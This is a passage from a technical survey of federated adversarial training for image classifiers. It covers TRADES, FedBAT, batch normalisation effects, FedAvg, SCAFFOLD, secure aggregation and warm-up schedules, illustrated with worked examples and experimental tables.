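Zhang, Xing and colleagues propose a different way of balancing accuracy against robustness. They start by dividing a model's errors under attack into two parts. The clean error is the share of inputs that the model gets wrong without any attack. The boundary error is the share that it gets right but that lie within ε of the decision boundary, where an attacker can push them across. Their method, TRADES, has one term for each part:

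$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\Big[L(\theta,x,y) + \beta \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x)\,\|\,f_\theta(x+\delta)\big)\Big]$$

f_θ(x) is the model's list of probabilities for the labels, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two such lists are identical and grows as they differ more. The paper writes the coefficient β as 1/λ. The first term trains the model to be accurate on clean inputs, and the second trains it to keep the same prediction under attack, whether or not that prediction is correct.

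For the first input in the worked example, the divergence between the predictions before and after the attack is 0.041. With β = 6, the total loss is 0.371 + 6 × 0.041 = 0.617, compared with 0.598 for the ordinary loss on the adversarial input.

The attack also changes, with the client now searching for the input that moves the prediction furthest. The search can't start from the clean input, where the divergence is at its minimum and the gradient is zero, so TRADES first adds a little random noise. The second term does not use the label, so unlabelled data can contribute to it. That could be useful on clients such as phones, where few photographs have labels.

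On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 0.031 and 20 steps of PGD as the test, raising β moved a small network steadily from accuracy towards robustness:

| β | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31 | 26.53 |
| 1 | 87.01 | 44.68 |
| 3 | 83.82 | 49.67 |
| 5 | 81.72 | 50.64 |

Most of the robustness is gained by β = 1, and after that each extra point of robustness lowers clean accuracy by roughly a point. On MNIST, clean accuracy barely changed over the same range.

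Zhang, Xing and colleagues also compared TRADES with the older objectives on a larger CIFAR-10 network. The weighted mixture of Kurakin and colleagues reached 85.25% clean and 45.89% robust accuracy, and the adversarial-only training of Mądry and colleagues reached 87.30% and 47.04%. TRADES with β = 1 did better than either on both measures, with 88.64% and 49.14%. With β = 6, its clean accuracy fell to 84.92% and its robust accuracy rose to 56.61%. This is good evidence for TRADES in central training, where it remains a standard baseline. For example, *SORA* (2026), a paper on faster adversarial training, compares its method with TRADES at β = 6.

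The advantage does not carry over reliably to federated learning. Chen and colleagues gave clients different mixes of labels and compared MixFAT with a federated version of TRADES. On CIFAR-10, both had about 26.3% robust accuracy under 20-step PGD, and MixFAT's clean accuracy was 7 points higher. On SVHN, MixFAT got stuck below 20% clean accuracy, while TRADES reached 56.96%. With uneven data, the choice of loss can matter a lot, but neither loss is consistently better.

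### FedBAT: a paired loss for federated clients

Qiao, Adhikary and colleagues (2024), in *Federated Hybrid Training and Self-Adversarial Distillation*, bring the paired objective into federated learning. In their method, FedBAT, each client minimizes

$$(1-\lambda)\,L(\theta, x, y) + \lambda\,L(\theta, x_{\text{adv}}, y)$$

plus an extra term described below. Apart from the name of the weight and the use of PGD, this part is the objective that Goodfellow and colleagues used in 2014. Here the weight λ plays the part of r, but the client can adjust it without attacking more or fewer examples.

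The extra term is meant to keep clients with different data from drifting apart. It works as follows:

1. Each client randomly crops, flips or rotates its clean images and runs them through the model. For each class, it averages the features, which are the numbers that the network computes just before its final decision.
2. It sends these class averages to the server along with its model parameters.
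3. The server averages them over all clients and sends the result back.
4. During the next round, each client adds a penalty for the squared distance between the features of its adversarial examples and the shared clean average for the same class.

Qiao and colleagues consider the class averages privacy-friendly because each one combines many images. This argument is less convincing when a client has only one image of a class, because the average is then just that image's features.

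The FedBAT experiments tested CIFAR-10 models with a perturbation budget of 8/255 against AutoAttack, a strong combination of several attacks. With clients' data unevenly distributed, training on adversarial examples alone gave 43.28% clean and 20.24% robust accuracy, while FedBAT gave 45.98% and 20.70%. The gains are small, and this comparison does not separate the effect of the mixed loss from that of the feature penalty. Plain federated averaging had 58.06% clean accuracy, so FedBAT recovered less than a fifth of the clean accuracy lost to adversarial training.

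Their analysis also understates FedBAT's computation. It includes a factor of two for processing the clean and adversarial forms of each example, which it then drops as a constant, but omits the T PGD steps that generate the adversarial examples. With those steps included, a batch takes 2 + T times the computation of a clean batch, or 12 times for T = 10.

### Batch normalisation with mixed inputs

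The mixed gradient splits into a clean sum and an adversarial sum only if each example's loss is independent of the rest of the batch. Batch normalisation, a layer in many image networks, breaks this condition. During training, it subtracts the batch mean from each channel and divides by the batch standard deviation. An adversarial example therefore changes the output for every clean example in its batch, and the client no longer minimises exactly the mixed loss J.

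Suppose a channel's clean examples have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and its adversarial examples have a mean of 1 and a variance of 4. An evenly mixed batch then has a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 2.75. After batch normalization, the clean half has a mean of about −0.3 and a variance of 0.36, and the adversarial half has a mean of about 0.3 and a variance of 1.45. The layer has standardized the batch as a whole, but neither half separately. At test time, the inputs may be all clean or all adversarial, and the running averages fit neither case.

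Xie and Yuille (2019), in *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, measured the damage on ImageNet. They trained a deep network with 30-step PGD and a budget of 16/255, then tested it with a 2,000-step attack targeting a randomly chosen wrong class.

| Training examples | Normalisation | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean and adversarial, paired | Batch, shared statistics | 20.9 |
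| Adversarial only | Batch | 39.2 |
| Clean and adversarial, paired | Batch, separate statistics (adversarial set used in testing) | 38.3 |
| Clean and adversarial, paired | Group | 39.0 |

Removing the clean images nearly doubled robustness, but so did keeping them and changing the normalisation. With separate statistics, the network normalises clean and adversarial examples in separate batches but shares all its other parameters between them. Group normalisation computes the mean and variance within each image, so the other images in the batch don't affect it. The poor result in the top row therefore comes mostly from the shared statistics, and the clean examples themselves do little harm to robustness.

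Xie and Yuille explain this by supposing that clean and adversarial images behave like data from two different domains. They found that adversarial images produced larger means and variances, which supports the idea. They also took a network trained only on adversarial images and retuned just its normalisation layers on clean ones, which raised clean accuracy from 62.3% to 73%. The reverse procedure, starting from a network trained on clean images, gave no robustness.

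Separate statistics are hard to use in practice because nobody knows at test time whether an image is clean or adversarial. The network reached 79.3% clean accuracy with the clean statistics, but only 64.4% with the adversarial statistics, which are required for the robust score in the table. Group normalisation avoids this choice and reached 67.5% clean accuracy, higher than the network did with the adversarial statistics.

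Shared statistics also made the network's robustness depend more on the strength of the training attack. When Xie and Yuille cut the training attack from 30 steps to 10, the robust accuracy of the paired network with shared statistics fell from 20.9% to 3.2%, while the adversarial-only network lost 2.4 points. This matters for federated clients, which rarely have the compute for 30 steps.

The result seems to contradict Kurakin and colleagues, who recommended batch normalisation for large-scale adversarial training and found it important to put clean and adversarial examples in the same batch. However, they trained on one-step attacks and their networks had little robustness to iterative ones, so their tests would not have revealed the problem Xie and Yuille found.

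The problem depends on how much adversarial inputs differ from clean ones. Xie and Yuille did not see it on ImageNet at a perturbation budget of 8/255, and they cite earlier work in which mixed training worked on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet. Most FAT experiments use small datasets like these three, so they probably understate the risk for a federation that trains on larger images with larger budgets.

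Of the two remedies, group normalisation looks easier to use on a client because federated batches can be very small. Zizzo and colleagues used batches of 10 on FE-MNIST and began training with r = 0.1, which is one adversarial example per batch. Separate statistics for the adversarial examples would then be computed from a single image at a time. Group normalisation also leaves no batch statistics for clients to share, which matters when only some of them train adversarially.

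## How the server combines the clients' updates

A client that has computed a mixed gradient can send it to the server immediately, or keep training and send the resulting parameters. McMahan and colleagues call these procedures FedSGD and FedAvg, respectively. In both, the server averages what the clients send, giving more weight to clients with more data.

### One round of FAT

With η for the learning rate, one round of FAT with FedAvg runs as follows:

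```
Server:
    choose the clients for this round and send them θ

Each chosen client m, in parallel:
    θ_m ← θ
    repeat E times (one pass over the local data each time):
        shuffle the n_m examples and split them into batches of N
        for each batch:
            attack the first K = r·N examples, using θ_m
            g ← mean gradient of the loss at θ_m, over the K adversarial
                and the N − K clean examples
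            θ_m ← θ_m − η·g
    send θ_m and n_m to the server

Server:
    n ← sum of n_m over the chosen clients
    θ ← sum of (n_m / n)·θ_m
```

The client attacks its own copy θ_m, which matches the shared model θ only at the first batch, and keeps the clean originals for later passes. Shah, Dube and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial training in communication constrained federated learning*, describe nearly the same round, except that their clients attack every example and the last line is a replaceable fusion function.

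### FedSGD and FedAvg

In FedSGD each client computes one gradient over all its data and sends it. Writing x̃ for an example that may be clean or adversarial, the client's gradient and the server's step are

$$g_m = \frac{1}{n_m}\sum_{i=1}^{n_m}\nabla_\theta L(\theta,\tilde x_i,y_i), \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{n_m}{n}\,g_m$$

The client could also take the step itself and send θ − ηg_m. Averaging these models with the same weights gives the same result, since the weights add up to 1 and the θ terms combine into a single θ. Once the method is in this form, nothing stops a client from taking more than one step before it reports, and this gives FedAvg:

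$$\theta_m \leftarrow \theta_m - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta_m;\text{batch}) \;\;\text{(repeated)}, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{n_m}{n}\,\theta_m$$

A client with n_m local examples takes E·n_m/N steps per round, where E is the number of passes over its data and N is the batch size. With 600 images, batches of 50 and E = 20, it takes 240 steps. FedSGD is the special case where the client makes one pass with its whole dataset as a single batch.

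Clients take many local steps to reduce communication. McMahan and colleagues expected phones to upload at 1 MB/s or less and considered computation on the phone "essentially free" by comparison. In their experiments, FedAvg needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds than FedSGD. Adversarial training weakens the argument for many local steps, because the PGD steps make each extra local epoch take several times as much computation.

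In the worked example, client A holds two examples and computes a mixed gradient of (−0.047, 0.030). Client B holds six examples, attacks half of them as A does, and gets (−0.10, 0.05). Both start from θ = (2, −1), and the learning rate is 1.

| Client | Examples | Mixed gradient | Parameters after one local step |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | (−0.047, 0.030) | (2.047, −1.030) |
| B | 6 | (−0.100, 0.050) | (2.100, −1.050) |
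| Weighted average | 8 | (−0.087, 0.045) | (2.087, −1.045) |

The first entry of the average gradient is (2 × (−0.047) + 6 × (−0.10))/8 = −0.087, and the second is (2 × 0.030 + 6 × 0.05)/8 = 0.045. The new shared model is (2.087, −1.045) whether the server averages gradients or parameters. An unweighted average would have counted each of A's examples three times as heavily as each of B's.

The step makes the model slightly more robust on A's attacked input, raising its margin under attack from 0.2 to 0.208. The input's clean margin rises from 0.8 to 0.835, but the weights have also grown, so an attacker with ε = 0.2 can now lower a margin by 0.626 instead of 0.6.

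In the first FAT experiments, Zizzo and colleagues combined features of FedSGD and FedAvg on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. All 51 clients had equal amounts of data and took part in every round. Each client trained on one batch of 64 and then sent updated weights, as in FedAvg, although it had taken only one step, as in FedSGD. The clients also used Adam, an optimiser that rescales the gradient, instead of plain gradient descent. Each round used 3,264 images, half of them adversarial, so one pass over MNIST took about 18 rounds. On FE-MNIST, they used ordinary FedAvg, with three clients per round each training for a full epoch with plain stochastic gradient descent.

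### When the average equals central training

Under some conditions, averaging is exactly equivalent to adversarial training on pooled data. Suppose that every client takes part, uses all its data as one batch, takes a single plain gradient step, and attacks the same share r of its examples. The server weights clients by size. Substituting the formula for g_m into the average gives

$$\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{n_m}{n}\,g_m = \sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{n_m}{n}\cdot\frac{1}{n_m}\sum_{i=1}^{n_m}\nabla_\theta L(\theta,\tilde x_{m,i},y_{m,i}) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{i=1}^{n_m}\nabla_\theta L(\theta,\tilde x_{m,i},y_{m,i})$$

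The factors n_m cancel, which leaves a plain mean over all n examples. A central trainer would have the same inputs x̃. The clean examples are unchanged, and FGSM and PGD compute the adversarial ones using only the input x, its label y and the parameters θ. Every client has the same θ at the start of the round, so a central trainer attacking the same examples would make the same adversarial versions. The average is therefore the mixed gradient on the pooled data.

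If PGD starts from a random point, the inputs match only if the random numbers do. Otherwise, the two gradients agree on average over the random starts. Because all clients use the same r, the result is a gradient of the mixed objective J on the pooled data, with the adversarial examples spread over the clients in proportion to their data. If their shares differ, the same algebra holds, but the adversarial part over-represents clients that use a larger share of adversarial examples.

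The conditions do not require the clients' data to be IID. A client that holds only images of threes and sevens contributes exactly the terms those images would contribute in central training. Any gap in robustness between FAT and central adversarial training with the same settings must therefore come from breaking one of the conditions, and practical federations usually break several.

### Several local steps

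After its first local step, each client has its own parameters and computes gradients for those rather than for the shared model. In FAT, the clients' training inputs can diverge too. The attack would stay the same in the worked example, because FGSM on that model depends only on the signs of the weights, which a small step does not change. In a deep network, a small step can change the attack. Shah and colleagues argue that adversarial examples can become closely tuned to one client's data and model, and so differ greatly from other clients' examples.

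*SCAFFOLD* (Karimireddy, Kale and colleagues, 2019) explains the underlying problem, client drift, in a setting without attacks. Each client's parameters move towards the optimum for its own data, so their average moves towards the mean of the clients' optima, which is generally not the optimum for the pooled data.

Averaging the clients' models after several local steps can move the shared model away from the optimum, even when the model has only one parameter. Suppose two clients with equal data have the losses ½θ² and 4.5(θ − 1)². These losses are lowest at 0 and 1, and their average is lowest at 0.9. If the shared model starts at 0.9, the clients' gradients are 0.9 and −0.9, so after one local step their updates cancel and the average stays at 0.9. With a learning rate of 0.1 and two local steps, the clients reach 0.729 and 0.999, and the average falls to 0.864. If both clients train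 until they stop improving, the average is 0.5.

Karimireddy and colleagues proved that drift occurs even when all clients take part and use exact gradients. For some losses, the error after R rounds is at least proportional to G²/R², where G is a bound on how much the clients' gradients differ. Adversarial training probably increases this difference. Zhu, Yao and colleagues (2023) observed in *Combating Exacerbated Heterogeneity for Robust Models in Federated Learning* that clients drifted further apart as the training attack became stronger.

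### Sampled clients

When only some clients take part in a round, the server averages updates computed from only some of the data. When Zizzo and colleagues picked three of 3,500 FE-MNIST users per round, each round's adversarial examples all came from three people's handwriting.

The server should weight each sampled client by its share of the sampled clients' data. Early versions of McMahan and colleagues' paper instead summed over all clients in the server's formula, which a later version marks as an error and corrects. This error has a large effect when clients send parameters. If the server sampled only client A in the worked example but kept its weight of 2/8, the new model would be about (0.51, −0.26), a quarter of the size it should be.

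McMahan and colleagues note that FedSGD with sampled clients still gives the right gradient on average. This holds exactly when clients have equal amounts of data. If the server in the worked example picks one of the two clients with equal probability, the expected gradient is (−0.074, 0.040), while the pooled gradient is (−0.087, 0.045). Li, Sahu and colleagues (2018) avoid this bias in *Federated Optimization in Heterogeneous Networks* by having the server pick each client with probability proportional to its amount of data and then take a plain average. Client B would then have a 75% chance of selection, and the expected gradient would match the pooled one.

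### Local optimisers

Adam, which Zizzo and colleagues used on the clients, divides each parameter's step by a running estimate of the size of its recent gradients. On the first step, it therefore moves each parameter by about the learning rate η, whether the gradient is large or small. Suppose two clients with equal data have gradients of 0.9 and −0.1 for some parameter. The pooled gradient is 0.4, so central training with Adam would lower the parameter by about η. If each client runs Adam itself, one lowers the parameter by about η and the other raises it by the same amount, so the average does not change.

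On later steps, the result depends on each client's history. If a client keeps its running Adam estimates between rounds, they reflect its own training path and not the shared model's. If it resets them, every round starts with a step like the one above, and with one batch per round the server averages little more than the signs of the clients' gradients. Running Adam on the server, with the averaged gradient as input, avoids the problem.

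### Batch normalisation across clients

Batch normalisation breaks the proof in two places. First, each example's gradient depends on the rest of its batch, so a client's gradient sum differs from the one a central trainer would compute over the same examples. Second, if the layer uses batch statistics while the attack runs, the input gradient for an image depends on the other images in its batch, so the same image can lead to different adversarial examples on different clients.

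Wang, Shi and Chang (2023), in *Why Batch Normalization Damage Federated Learning on Non-IID Data?*, analyse the effect of batch normalisation on ordinary, non-adversarial training. The clients' gradients average to the gradient on the pooled data only if all clients normalise with the pooled data's statistics, which no client can compute alone. They cite an experiment in which a 20-layer network with batch normalisation reached 85% accuracy on IID data and 60% on non-IID data. In their own tests, accuracy dropped sharply on non-IID data even with one local step, where theory would predict a result close to central training without batch normalisation.

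The statistics the server stores for test time are also wrong. Suppose a channel has a variance of 1 on each of two equal-sized clients, but its mean is 0 on one and 2 on the other. The variance over the pooled data is 2 because the means differ, but averaging the clients' variances gives 1. *Hybrid Batch Normalisation* (2025) describes the difficulty of obtaining good global statistics during training as the main problem with batch normalisation in federated learning, and proposes a method to solve it.

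Wang and colleagues show that, besides correcting the means and variances, the clients must agree on the gradients of the loss with respect to these statistics, which the backward pass uses. In their method, FedTAN, the clients exchange both kinds of value layer by layer, which requires many more messages.

Some FAT methods instead exclude the statistics from the average. In *Federated Robustness Propagation* (2021), clients that train adversarially keep separate statistics for clean and adversarial inputs, and the server averages the remaining parameters as usual.

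The proof holds again with group normalisation, because each image is normalised separately. Wang and colleagues object that group normalisation is sensitive to noise in individual inputs, which would be worrying for a model under attack. But Xie and Yuille's group-normalised network was about as robust as their best alternatives, so the objection seems weaker for FAT than for federated learning in general.

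### Why averaging trained models works at all

When clients take many local steps, the server averages their models instead of their gradients. For a logistic model like the one in the worked example, the worst-case loss is convex in θ, so the averaged model's loss cannot exceed the weighted average of the client models' losses. Deep networks have no such guarantee, and averaging them can give a poor model. Two networks can compute the same function with their hidden units in a different order, and averaging them would mix unrelated units.

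McMahan and colleagues tested this on two MNIST models, each trained on its own 600 images for 240 steps. When the models started from different random parameters, their average performed badly. When they started from the same random parameters, their average had a much lower loss on the full training set than either model. In FedAvg, the server sends all clients the same θ at the start of each round, so they always start from the same parameters.

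Shah and colleagues repeated the test with adversarial training. Two clients held IID parts of CIFAR-10, started from the same parameters and trained independently on adversarial examples. The researchers then combined the two models as wθ₁ + (1 − w)θ₂ for values of w from −0.2 to 1.2 and measured the loss on the whole training set. The averaged models had a significantly lower loss than either client's model on both clean and adversarial images.

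This is encouraging, because averaging could have preserved accuracy on clean images while creating new weak points that neither client had trained against. However, the test is very easy, with only two clients, IID data and a single round of averaging. It shows that local adversarial training and averaging can work together, but gives little reason to expect the same when clients have very different data.

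### FedProx and SCAFFOLD

FedProx, the method of Li and colleagues, adds a penalty to each client's loss for moving away from the shared model it received:

$$\min_{\theta_m}\; F_m(\theta_m) + \frac{\mu}{2}\,\lVert\theta_m-\theta\rVert^2$$

F_m is the client's ordinary loss, which in FAT is its mixed loss, and μ sets the strength of the penalty. The server's part is unchanged, and the method is FedAvg if μ = 0 and clients use plain gradient descent and do equal amounts of local work. In the one-parameter example with μ = 1, clients that train until they stop improving end at 0.45 and 0.99, so the average is 0.72 instead of 0.5. The penalty reduces drift but does not remove it, and a larger μ also slows useful progress. FedProx also lets slow devices send whatever work they have finished, whereas FedAvg implementations commonly drop those devices. This could matter more in FAT because PGD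 makes slow devices even slower.

SCAFFOLD, the method of Karimireddy and colleagues, corrects the direction of each local step instead of limiting its length. Each client keeps a control variate c_m, an estimate of its own gradient, and the server keeps the average of these, c. The local step becomes

$$\theta_m \leftarrow \theta_m - \eta\,\big(g_m(\theta_m) - c_m + c\big)$$

The client subtracts its own control variate, c_m, from each gradient and adds the average of all clients' control variates. In the one-parameter example, the control variates settle at 0.9 and −0.9, which average to 0. Both corrected gradients are then zero at the right answer, 0.9, so the model stays there however many steps the clients take. *Scaffold with Stochastic Gradients* (2025) also describes the ideal correction as the one that makes every client's corrected gradient zero at the shared optimum. After each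 round, the client updates c_m from the steps it took, which needs no extra gradients, and sends the change to the server along with its model. If all control variates are zero, SCAFFOLD is the same as FedAvg.

SCAFFOLD has stronger theory behind it. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that it converges no matter how much the clients' data differs. However, it roughly doubles the communication, and clients have to store an estimate, c_m, between rounds. A phone that takes part once a week would correct its steps with an old estimate. In FAT the estimate may go out of date faster, because the adversarial examples used to compute it change with the model.

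Zhu and colleagues ran FAT with all three methods on non-IID data. Robust accuracy here is accuracy under 20 steps of PGD.

| Method | CIFAR-10, clean / robust (%) | CIFAR-100, clean / robust (%) | SVHN, clean / robust (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 58.13 / 32.56 | 34.63 / 15.40 | 91.52 / 68.98 |
| FedProx | 59.95 / 33.83 | 31.93 / 15.30 | 91.00 / 68.48 |
| SCAFFOLD | 61.44 / 34.08 | 39.98 / 19.34 | 90.82 / 69.51 |

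SCAFFOLD had the highest robust accuracy on all three datasets, although its lead on SVHN was smaller than the variation between runs. FedProx helped only on CIFAR-10. The gains were modest except for SCAFFOLD's on CIFAR-100. Neither method was designed for adversarial examples.

### Secure aggregation

The server can average the clients' gradients without knowing what any one client sent. Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2016) point out in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* that two sums are enough for a gradient step: the total number of examples, Σn_m, and the total gradient, Σn_m·g_m. Secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol, lets the server compute such sums without seeing the individual terms.

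Each pair of clients agrees on a random mask, which one of them adds to its update and the other subtracts. In the worked example, A's term is 2 × (−0.047, 0.030) = (−0.094, 0.060) and B's is 6 × (−0.10, 0.05) = (−0.60, 0.30). With the mask (0.7, −0.4), A sends (0.606, −0.340) and B sends (−1.30, 0.70). Neither message reveals the gradient behind it, but the masks cancel in the sum, which is (−0.694, 0.360). Dividing by 8 gives (−0.087, 0.045) as before. The real protocol uses whole numbers that wrap around at a fixed limit, so each masked value looks completely random.

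The scheme fails if a client disappears after the others have added their masks, because the masks they share with it no longer cancel. Clients therefore split their secrets into shares among the other clients, and if enough of these remain, the server can rebuild the missing masks. But if an update merely arrives late, the server could use the rebuilt masks to uncover it. To prevent this, each client also adds a personal mask, and the others reveal shares of either its pairwise masks or its personal mask, never both.

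With 16-bit values, a client using the secure aggregation protocol sends 1.73 times as much data as it would if it sent its update openly, in a group of 1,024 clients with about a million parameters. The ratio rises to 1.98 with 16,384 clients and 17 million parameters. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2017) gives security proofs, including for a version that protects clients from a server that deliberately deviates from the protocol.

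FAT can use secure aggregation without changes, since a mixed gradient is a vector like any other. But secure aggregation does not protect the sum of the updates. In a text model, the server can still tell from the sum that someone in the group typed a certain word. In a federation of two, each client can work out the other's update from the new model if it knows how much data both hold.

Zizzo and colleagues use "secure aggregation" differently, to refer to Krum, trimmed mean and Bulyan, which protect the model from dishonest clients by filtering out suspicious updates. These rules compare individual updates, which the protocol of Bonawitz and colleagues hides, so a server cannot simply apply them to masked updates.

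## The share of adversarial examples in each batch

Before federated training starts, someone has to choose r, the fraction of each batch that clients turn into adversarial examples. This fraction determines how much computation the clients do and how the model trades clean accuracy for robustness. On some datasets, it also determines whether the model learns anything.

### What each share optimises

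Rearranging the terms of the mixed objective J gives

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[L(\theta,x,y)\big] + r\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,x+\delta,y) - L(\theta,x,y)\Big]$$

The second expectation is the extra loss that an attacker can cause. It is never negative, because the attacker can always leave the input unchanged. The share r is the weight on this extra loss. At r = 0, training minimises only the clean loss. At r = 0.5, the objective is the average of the clean loss and the worst-case loss. At r = 1, the clean loss cancels out, which leaves the min-max objective. This objective still limits the clean loss, because the loss on an unaltered input cannot exceed the worst-case loss, but reducing the clean loss alone does not improve it.

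In the worked example, no model can correctly classify both of the client's inputs, (0.5, 0.2) with the label +1 and (0.1, 0.6) with the label −1, once an attacker has altered them. The table compares two sets of parameters. With θ = (0, 0), the model gives each label a probability of 50% for every input. With θ = (4, −3), it gives the correct label of each clean input a probability of 80%.

| Parameters | Clean loss | Worst-case loss | J at r = 0 | J at r = 0.5 | J at r = 1 |
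|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| (4, −3) | 0.220 | 0.693 | 0.220 | 0.457 | 0.693 |

At r = 1, the useful model and the constant classifier have the same training loss, and no other parameters achieve a lower one, so moving away from the constant classifier would not lower the loss. At r = 0.5, the useful model has a clearly lower loss, although it is no more robust.

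### Why a high share can stop a model from learning

For a logistic model like this one, the constant classifier is optimal exactly when no entry of the average of yx is larger in absolute value than rε. If the parameters start at zero and move a small distance s in direction w, the clean loss falls by about s/2 times the average of y(w·x). Attacking a share r of the examples adds back about s/2 times rε(|w₁| + |w₂|). Since J is convex for this model, the constant classifier is optimal exactly when no direction gives a net decrease, which is equivalent to the condition above. In the worked example the average is (0.2, −0.2), so with ε = 0.2 the model reaches this limit at r = 1. Only the product rε matters here, so halving r helps as much as halving the perturbation budget ε.

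Liu, Salzmann and colleagues (2020), in *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training*, proved a related result for linear classifiers with three or more classes, trained on adversarial examples only. Above a certain budget, the best parameters are all zero and training fails completely. The proof does not cover deep networks, whose loss is not convex. But most initialisation schemes start a deep network's parameters close to zero, and in experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, larger budgets made it harder for networks to leave this region. Some runs ended with a constant classifier.

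Liu and colleagues also found that adversarial training makes gradients less stable. For parameters θ₁ and θ₂, they bound the change in the gradient of the worst-case loss by

$$L_{\theta\theta}\,\lVert\theta_1-\theta_2\rVert + 2\varepsilon L_{\theta x}$$

The constants L_θθ and L_θx bound how fast the gradient changes with the parameters and with the input, respectively. The second term, 2εL_θx, does not shrink as θ₁ and θ₂ get closer, because a tiny change in the parameters can move the worst-case input from one side of the perturbation budget to the other. In a mixed batch, only the adversarial examples can move this way, so if they make up a fraction r of the batch, the term falls to 2rεL_θx.

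The simplest illustration has one input, x = 1, one parameter and the loss log(1 + e^(θx)), which falls as θ becomes more negative. The attacker raises x to 1 + ε when θ is positive and lowers it to 1 − ε when θ is negative, so the slope of the worst-case loss jumps from (1 − ε)/2 to (1 + ε)/2 at θ = 0. With ε = 1.2, the slope is −0.1 on the left and 1.1 on the right, so a model that starts near zero gets stuck there. Attacking only half of the examples changes the slopes to 0.2 and 0.8. Both are positive, so the model can move towards negative θ and learn.

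As a remedy, Liu and colleagues propose starting with a small ε, raising it, and then varying it in cycles. This gave better robust accuracy than a constant ε, required no extra computation and made training less sensitive to the learning rate. It supports starting with a low r only indirectly, because they changed ε and attacked every example throughout.

Warm-up, which means starting training with a low r, can only help if the final objective has a good solution that training fails to find from its starting point. It would have no lasting benefit in the worked example, because at r = 1 the constant classifier is as good as any other model. Deep networks can have much better solutions far from the starting point, and a warm-up on mostly clean data may bring the model close enough to reach them.

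### The FE-MNIST warm-up experiment

Zizzo and colleagues ran into this problem when they moved from small, evenly divided datasets to FE-MNIST, which has 62 classes of characters and 3,500 users, each holding only their own handwriting. In each of 2,500 rounds, three users trained for one epoch with a batch size of 10 and a learning rate of 0.004. That makes 7,500 client selections, or about two per user on average.

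Training was unstable and failed to converge when the adversarial share of each batch, r, was 0.5 or 1. Zizzo and colleagues then tried a warm-up, in which clients used r = 0.1 for the first 200 rounds and a larger share for the remaining 2,300. The best version increased the share to eight of the ten examples in each batch after the warm-up. At most 600 clients, or 17%, had taken part by then.

| Training method | Robust accuracy (%) | Clean accuracy (%) |
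|---|---|---|
| Plain federated averaging, no adversarial examples | 0.0 | 82.61 |
| FAT, r = 0.1 for 200 rounds, then 0.5 | 27.68 | 74.81 |
| FAT, r = 0.1 for 200 rounds, then 0.8 | 33.69 | 72.28 |
| Central adversarial training | 37.21 | 82.11 |

Of the final shares tried, from 0.5 to 0.9, 0.8 gave the highest robust accuracy. Compared with 0.5, it raised robust accuracy by 6 points and lowered clean accuracy by 2.5 points. With 40 PGD steps, a batch takes 33 times as much computation as a clean batch at a share of 0.8, and 21 times as much at 0.5.

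The central model had the same trouble converging at r = 0.5 and r = 1, and also needed a warm-up at 0.1. Federated learning was therefore not the main cause of the failure, although sampling three users per round may have made it worse. The remaining gap between the central and federated models is hard to interpret because the central model used a different optimiser, Adam.

Training converged much more slowly with a longer warm-up, in which clients stayed at r = 0.1 for 400 rounds before the jump. Kurakin and colleagues had tested a similar delay in central training on ImageNet, using only clean images for the first 0, 10,000, 20,000 or 40,000 of about 150,000 steps. Clean accuracy stayed within 0.2 points in every case. Longer delays reduced accuracy on strongly perturbed images by up to 4%, while the effect of the 10,000-step delay was not statistically significant. In both experiments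 the better schedules spent less than a tenth of training on the warm-up. Kurakin and colleagues' network also learned without the delay, which they used so that they could start many experiments from the same partly trained model.

Larger batches also slowed convergence on FE-MNIST, probably because clients trained for a single epoch per round and so took fewer steps.

The robust accuracies in the table are probably too high. When Zizzo and colleagues attacked their FE-MNIST models with 100 PGD steps and 40 random restarts, robust accuracy dropped by 10–20%, which was more than they expected, and they could not explain why. If they mean percentage points, the best federated model's robust accuracy fell to only about 14% to 24%. The drop affected all the models, so 0.8 may still be the best share, but they do not report how the models ranked under the stronger attack.

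### Mixed against adversarial-only training

Chen and colleagues compared mixed batches (MixFAT) with training only on adversarial examples (r = 1), which they call FedPGD. In their standard setting, five clients held CIFAR-10 images and all took part in each of 150 rounds. Each client trained for one epoch per round, using 10-step PGD with a budget of 8/255. They tested the models with 20-step PGD.

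With IID data, adversarial-only training had 4.6 points more robust accuracy than mixed training and 3.7 points less clean accuracy. When the labels were skewed, so that some clients had many images of one class and few or none of another, mixed training had 6.4 points more clean accuracy and almost the same robust accuracy.

| CIFAR-10 setting | Mixed, clean / robust (%) | Adversarial-only, clean / robust (%) |
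|---|---|---|
| IID data, 5 clients | 79.62 / 37.57 | 75.89 / 42.16 |
| Skewed labels, 5 clients | 53.35 / 26.27 | 46.96 / 26.74 |
| Skewed labels, 20 clients | 26.59 / 18.24 | 29.38 / 18.19 |
| Skewed labels, 100 clients | 20.85 / 14.41 | 23.86 / 15.37 |
| Skewed labels, 5 clients, VGG-8 network | 59.60 / 34.99 | 62.21 / 34.89 |
| Skewed labels, 5 clients, ResNet-18 network | 67.54 / 38.25 | 65.48 / 30.04 |

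The advantage of mixing under skewed labels depended on the number of clients and the network. Adversarial-only training had higher clean accuracy with 20 or more clients, and also on VGG-8, which is deeper than the standard network. On ResNet-18, which is deeper still, mixed training had higher clean accuracy and was 8 points better in robust accuracy. The degree of label skew made little difference. Across four levels of skew with five clients, mixed training was 2 to 6 points better in clean accuracy, and the two methods differed by at most half a point in robust accuracy.

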